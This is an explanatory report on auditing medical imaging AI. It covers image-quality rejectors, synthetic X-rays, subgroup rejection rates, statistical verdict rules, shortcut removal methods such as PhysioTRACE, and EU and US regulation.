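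The system rejected photographs below a certain quality to protect its accuracy. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures to get them accepted.

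Nobody reported whether the nurses were right about those eyes. If specialists could read the rejected photographs, the system was rejecting images that were too poor only for the model, and sending them to a specialist would have spared patients a journey. Blur experiments with specialists, like those that set limits for tolerance tests, could show where the specialists' threshold for a readable image differs from the model's.

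Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes, 200 retinal specialists and a goal of screening 60% of those patients each year. If the system had rejected images from one patient in five nationwide, each specialist would have had about 2,700 extra visits a year.

A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The programme referred 31.5% of them, but this figure includes referrals for eye disease and poor eyesight as well as ungradable images, so it doesn't show how many were due to rejected images. Specialists also checked every image as a safety measure.

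Rejection rates can depend heavily on who takes the picture. The Hospitalist reports that 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable in a 2024 Temple University study. According to MDedge, photographs from the nine primary care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. A trained photographer took the pictures at the eye clinics, while medical assistants took them in primary care. Training may not explain the whole difference, because the patients and equipment could have differed too. If it explains much of it, training the assistants would help more than adjusting the rejection threshold.

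### Realistic X-rays of nobody

An image can pass every quality and content check and still not come from a real patient. In a study published in the Radiological Society of North America's journal *Radiology* (RSNA, 2026), 17 radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-ray images, half of them synthetic. ChatGPT made some of the synthetic images, and RoentGen, a chest X-ray generator, made the rest.

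The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT set without knowing the study's purpose. When researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% mentioned synthetic images. Once they knew that some images were synthetic, they classified 75% of them correctly on average, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Experience made no difference to their accuracy. Four vision-language models scored 57% to 85% on the ChatGPT images and 52% to 89% on the chest X-rays.

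An accuracy of 75% is far too low for screening. Suppose one X-ray in 1,000 is fake, and a radiologist correctly identifies 75% of real images and 75% of fakes. For every 1,000 images, the radiologist would flag about 250 real ones as fake, and would still miss one fake in four. Scores that measure how unfamiliar an image is may not help much either, because a generator learns to produce images that resemble real ones. The study did not test such scores.

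The researchers instead recommend proving where an image came from. If a technologist cryptographically signed each image when it was taken, the software could reject any file without a valid signature. Invisible watermarks could serve a similar purpose. Auditors should also take care with the images they alter, because an unlabelled copy of one of RoentMod's edited X-rays, for example, could pass for a patient's scan if it ended up in a hospital archive.

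### Auditing the rejector

A rejector is itself a model that can make mistakes, so it needs an audit of its own. An overall rejection rate can hide large differences between patients. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,400 suitable images in the worked example came from portable X-ray machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to be moved:

| Machine | Suitable images | Wrongly rejected | Rate |
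|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 8,400 | 336 | 4.0% |
| Portable | 1,000 | 134 | 13.4% |
| All | 9,400 | 470 | 5.0% |

The sickest patients would lose the model's help more than three times as often. To find such a gap, an auditor needs rejection rates broken down by machine, site, age, sex and skin colour where these matter. The auditor also needs specialists to judge a random sample of rejected images, because a group's higher rejection rate could mean that its images are worse.

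Accepted images need sampling as well, and the sample must be large. In the worked example, only 60 of 8,990 accepted images are unsuitable. A random sample of 300 would contain two unsuitable images on average, and about one sample in seven would contain none.

A score for unfamiliar images can single out a group of patients even when it works as intended. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) tested whether Mahalanobis distance could detect chest X-rays of a sex that was absent from the training images. The AUROC was 0.764 at the best layer of the network, compared with 0.751 for pacemakers at a different layer. If a developer trained a model mostly on men, a similar score might reject women more often. These rejections could correctly warn that the model is unreliable for women, but the remedy is to collect more images of women,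 because raising the threshold would only hide the problem.

The auditor should then track what happens to the rejected patients. Suppose 100 people with eye disease come for screening. The system accepts 80 of their images and detects the disease in 72, a sensitivity of 90%. If all 20 rejected patients see a specialist who finds the disease, the programme detects 92 cases. If only half of them see the specialist, it detects 82, and the reported 90% is too high for the programme as a whole. The records should show how many rejected patients had a follow-up, how long they waited and what the specialist found. If disease is much more common among rejected patients than among accepted ones, the sensitivity on accepted images was measured on an easier group.

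Finally, the rejector may rely on shortcuts. Selby and colleagues trained networks to recognise frontal chest X-rays. A network trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when the researchers removed the lettering, so it had partly relied on the lettering. Networks trained on images without lettering did well whether software had painted over the text or covered it with black boxes. At a hospital that labels its films differently, the first network could reject good images or accept side views.

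A rejector that uses the diagnostic model's features can also miss whatever those features don't capture. In the surgery videos, most methods had trouble detecting moderate smoke. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the smoke was often away from the instruments, so a network trained to recognise instruments barely responded to it. An auditor can test for such gaps by altering images, as in an audit of the diagnostic model, but measuring the rejection score instead of the diagnosis. A good X-ray should still be accepted after its lettering is removed, and an X-ray of the abdomen should still be rejected after a chest drain is added.

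## Deciding what the findings permit

The results of an audit may conflict. For example, a heat map might highlight the chest drain and the model might do much worse on patients without drains, yet erasing the drain barely changes the score. If nobody has decided beforehand how to combine such results, the developer or the auditor can easily believe whichever one suits them.

### Pass, fail or cannot decide

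Each expectation needs a margin, and the auditor has to fix it before seeing any results. Suppose the expectation is that erasing drains from X-rays of collapsed lungs should lower a model's sensitivity by no more than 5 percentage points. The verdict then depends on the whole 95% interval:

| Measured drop | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0 to 4 | Pass |
| 12 points | 8 to 16 | Fail |
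| 4 points | −2 to 10 | Cannot decide |

The last result is below the margin, but the true drop could be twice the margin. Calling it a pass would reward developers for running small tests. Testing four times as many images would roughly halve the width of the interval. If there are no more images, the verdict remains "cannot decide", which should not count as a pass in high-stakes use.

### Two methods with different weaknesses

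*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier test of a pneumothorax classifier that had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The gap could come from the model relying on drains, or from pneumothoraces without drains tending to be smaller. Erasing the drain from an image avoids this problem because the patient stays the same, but the erasure may leave traces that affect the score. If both methods indicate that the model relies on drains, the evidence is much stronger than from either alone. Agreement between two gradient heat maps would add less, because they can go wrong in the same way.

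Suppose each method detects a real reliance 80% of the time, raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and makes its errors independently of the other:

| | Both report reliance | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model relies on the drain | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Model does not | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.25% |

A sensible rule is to fail the model if both methods indicate reliance, and to pass it if neither does and both intervals lie within their margins. Any other result counts as "cannot decide". This rule makes wrongful failures very rare, but leaves undecided about a third of the cases where the model does rely on the feature. The auditor then needs a third check designed to resolve the disagreement, such as comparing the model's results on pneumothoraces of similar size with and without drains.

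### When there are many checks

An audit with twenty independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will probably raise at least one even if the model has no faults:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

One remedy is to lower the false-alarm rate of each check to 0.25%, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm down to 4.9%. Another is to repeat any failed check on new images and count the failure only if it recurs. A faultless model fails the same check twice only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), so the overall chance is again 4.9%.

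Requiring a model to pass every check can lead to rejecting a sound one. If a sound model has a 90% chance of passing each of twenty independent checks, it has only a 12% chance of passing them all. Larger tests are a better way to reduce these rejections than looser margins. Adding checks does not increase the risk of clearing a faulty model, because the model must still pass the check for its particular fault.

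A model can pass a long run of tests and still fail often enough to matter. If it fails on 1% of images, it has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 independent tests. So 300 passes are still compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, which would mean 500 failures a year in a hospital that takes 50,000 X-rays annually. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% by the same standard takes about 3,000 passes. These calculations assume that the tests are independent, so thirty altered copies of each of ten X-rays do not count as 300 tests.

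### What to do after a failed check

| Choice | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on balanced or edited images | The shortcut no longer predicts the label in training | Balancing needs counterexamples, such as collapsed lungs without drains, and edits can leave traces |
| Remove the feature from the activations | It is quick and leaves most of the model unchanged | It may remove signs of disease too, or miss part of the shortcut |
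| Narrow the intended use | The model needs no changes | Users have to keep to the limits |
| Add a rejection rule | The model stays available for unaffected images | Patients with rejected images need another route |
| Withhold the model | Nobody relies on a model that may be useless without its shortcut | Patients lose any real benefit |

Whether a rejection rule helps depends on when the shortcut does harm. Surgical ink causes false alarms when it is present, so a clinic can reject photographs with ink and ask for new ones taken before anyone marks the skin. The drain detector misses patients who have no drain, so rejecting X-rays with drains would leave it with only those patients. Using it only on patients who already have drains would be safer but pointless, since their doctors have already made the diagnosis.

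Retraining is usually the best option if counterexamples exist, but it can introduce new faults. For example, the network retrained on RoentMod's edited X-rays tended to score one disease too low when another was present.

### A repair that can be refused

Removing a feature from the activations may fail to fix the problem or may damage the model. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) tests for both. It studies heart (ECG) and brain (EEG) recordings rather than images, but the problem is similar. A recording device leaves traces in the signal, and if one device records more sick patients than another, a model can use those traces as a shortcut.

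The models they tested consist of a large pretrained network, which stays fixed, and a final layer trained for the diagnosis. The test works as follows:

1. Train one final layer on data in which the device predicts the diagnosis. Train a second, the control, with the same data weighted so that the two are unrelated.
2. Weight the test recordings so that device and diagnosis go together as in training, then reverse the relation. Measure how far each layer's AUROC falls.
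3. Subtract the control's fall from the first layer's. The difference, G, is the excess vulnerability.
4. Find the direction in the activations that separates the devices among patients with the same diagnosis. Remove it and calculate G again.
5. Certify the removal only if it lowers G by more than every random removal of the same size, and if the 95% interval for the loss of ordinary AUROC stays within a margin declared beforehand.

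As a formula:

G = (AUROC with the relation − AUROC with it reversed) for the first layer − the same difference for the control

The researchers planted a shortcut in EEG recordings by linking the choice of reference electrode to the diagnosis. In one example, the first layer's AUROC fell from 0.828 to 0.599, while the control's stayed at 0.768, so G was about 0.23. Removing the electrode signal brought G to nearly zero with no measurable loss of ordinary performance.

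The researchers then used 8,888 real ECGs from two devices. On one device, 82% of the recordings were normal, compared with 29% on the other. They ran a further test with two devices at another site, where the device used was almost unrelated to the diagnosis.

| Model | G before | G after | Change in ordinary AUROC | Verdict (margin 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder | 0.023 | 0.002 | −0.004 | Reliance, repair certified |
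| ECGFounder, other devices | 0.00007 | – | – | No reliance |
| CLEF-Small | 0.060 | 0.022 | −0.039 | Reliance, repair refused |

For ECGFounder, the repair removed 91% of the excess vulnerability and did better than all 100 random removals. A removal with no special effect would do that only about once in 101 tries. The repair for CLEF-Small also beat every random removal, so it would have looked successful without a limit on AUROC loss. But it lowered AUROC by almost four times the permitted amount, because the removed direction carried information about the disease.

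The word "device" should be interpreted with care, because a model that used only age, sex and the year of recording had a G of 0.061, so much of the difference between the devices lies in who was recorded and when.

The rule for "no reliance" is also too lenient. PhysioTRACE returns that verdict when G is below a minimum size (0.01) or when G's interval includes zero. A small test with a wide interval could therefore find "no reliance" in a model that does rely on the device. An auditor should require the upper end of the interval to be below the minimum size, and otherwise return "cannot decide".

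Mussabayeva and colleagues suggest that the method could also test for scanner or hospital effects in images. It needs test data with every combination of feature and diagnosis, because if a feature always occurs with the same diagnosis, no weighting can reverse that relation. For image models with sparse autoencoders, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a useful control. It switches off a chosen feature or a random one, and also runs the activations through the autoencoder with nothing switched off, because the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction can change the output by itself.

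### Agents that label shortcuts for suppression

PhysioTRACE needs a record of which device made each recording. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to look for the shortcut. Their training set contained 576 X-rays with both a pneumothorax and a drain, and 576 with neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly.

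A sparse autoencoder produced 12,288 features, and the researchers kept the 120 that best separated the two groups. For each feature, they showed the language model five X-rays with the feature's location highlighted and had it rate from 0 to 10 how likely the feature was to be a shortcut. With a prompt that mentioned drains, the model flagged 24 features as likely shortcuts. With a prompt that didn't mention drains but gave medical devices, lettering and image borders as examples of shortcuts, it flagged 38, including drains and ECG leads.

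The researchers used these features to sort other X-rays into those that probably showed the shortcut and those that probably didn't. The difference between the two groups' activations gave a direction, v, and they added further directions to cover drains in different positions. They then trained the classifier's final layer with a penalty. In its simplest form, with one direction, the total to minimise was:

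L = task error + λ × average of (∇S · v)²

The term in brackets is the sensitivity of the score S to the shortcut, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The classifier can still contain information about drains, but is penalized for using it.

Fel and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain and reported the lowest of the four. It was 33.3% without a repair and 56.0% after training on balanced data. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result using the features the language model had chosen.

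This is promising, but the repaired classifiers are not ready for hospital use. An accuracy of 56% on a yes-or-no question is only slightly better than tossing a coin. Each combination had only 25 test patients, so the 95% interval is about 37% to 73%, which is too wide to show that any repair beats balanced training.

The process was not fully automatic. The researchers sorted a pool of 600 X-rays that they had already balanced by drain status, and chose the settings using validation images with drain labels. Both steps required them to suspect drains in advance. An auditor can use the language model to find candidate features to suppress, but still needs counterexamples to check whether the suppression worked.

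### Testing the repaired model

Once developers have used a test set to choose a repair, accuracy on that set tends to overstate how well the repair works. Suppose they try ten equally good repairs, and each measured accuracy has an independent standard error of 3 percentage points. On average, the highest of the ten measurements will be about 4.6 points above the true accuracy. The bias is smaller if the repaired models make similar mistakes, but removing it requires testing the chosen repair on new images.

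New images also need labels showing whether the shortcut is present. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) uses a separate network to label drains. On held-out images, the network detected every drain and was 97.1% accurate, so all its errors were false positives. This suits the purpose because every image it labelled drain-free really was. It might miss some drains at another hospital, so someone should check a sample by hand.

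After a repair, the auditor has to repeat the whole search, not just the failed check. A model that can no longer use drains may turn to ECG wires or the lettering on portable X-rays, and the repair may have made it fail an expectation it met before. The old shortcut can also return in another form. Fel and colleagues trained a whole network on bird photographs with a penalty on one fixed direction for the background, and the network learned to represent the background along a different direction. Recalculating the direction during training largely solved this, but checking only the original direction would have missed the problem. The reliable test is to change the background in the image and see whether the model's answer changes.

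### What the law asks for

European and American rules focus on performance, along with documentation and risk management, and do not expressly require developers to show which features an image model relies on.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need an independent assessment under device law. Providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and test against measures and thresholds set in advance. They must also describe the system's known limits and make it transparent enough for users to interpret its output. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand those limits and override it. The transparency and oversight duties are the closest the Act comes to covering which features a model relies on, because a doctor can hardly interpret a pneumothorax score correctly without knowing that it reflects a chest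 drain. A developer whose audit finds such a shortcut would arguably have to disclose it, but the Act doesn't expressly require the audit.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Cars and aircraft come under separate product laws.

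A system that meets the official standards is presumed to comply with the AI Act. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The unfinished standards could still require tests of features. The duties for medical devices may also shrink. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equal protection and the Act's requirements can be limited, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Omnibus mainly bought time and made largely cosmetic changes.

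The transition rules could discourage developers from repairing old models. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A developer who retrains an old model to remove a shortcut might therefore take on new duties that they could have avoided by leaving it in, although device law applies either way.

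The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives recommendations for the whole life of an AI device, but it is a draft and not binding. The FDA has put the final version on its B-list of guidance to publish as resources permit. Developers mainly have to show that a device is safe and effective, or equivalent to one already on the market, and they do this mostly with evidence of performance.

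American rules make repairs easier. A change to a device with full premarket approval generally needs a new filing, but the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes an exception for changes that follow an authorised plan and keep the device safe and effective. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final but non-binding guidance on such plans for AI devices. A plan must include performance requirements, so a developer could add a minimum sensitivity for patients without drains.

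### Whether outcome trials would be enough

There is a serious case for running trials instead of doing most of this work. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because randomised trials have shown that patients benefit. Explanations of image models can be wrong, as the failures of heat maps show, and a convincing explanation may lead doctors to trust a bad model. A trial can also reveal problems that no audit of features would find, such as the rejected photographs and extra journeys in the Thai eye clinics.

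A trial would expose the drain detector even if no one suspected that it relied on drains. It flags only patients who have already been treated, so reading flagged X-rays first would not improve outcomes for untreated patients.

A trial tests one version of a model in certain hospitals for a limited time. Suppose a model recognises very ill patients partly by the image noise from the portable scanner used for them. It could speed up their care during the trial, then stop working when the hospital replaces the scanner. The trial's results would not reveal this risk, but a test with added scanner noise could. Trials also include few patients of any particular kind. If 2% of 10,000 emergency patients have a collapsed lung and the model reads half of the X-rays, it will process about 100 cases, too few to compare hospitals, scanners and sexes separately.

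Auditing first is also fairer to the patients in the trial. Erasing drains from stored X-rays takes days and puts nobody at risk, while the trial would reveal the model's reliance on drains only after delaying care for people with untreated collapsed lungs. Each significant repair also produces a new model, and few hospitals could afford to run another full trial on it.

The decision is hard when a model improves outcomes in a good trial but relies on a feature that experts can't yet accept or dismiss. Withholding the model would deny patients a proven benefit. It seems reasonable to allow its use under the conditions of the trial, track how common the feature is among incoming images, and retest the model when the equipment or the patients change. The case for using a model that passes its audit but has had no trial is weaker, because nobody has shown that using it helps patients.
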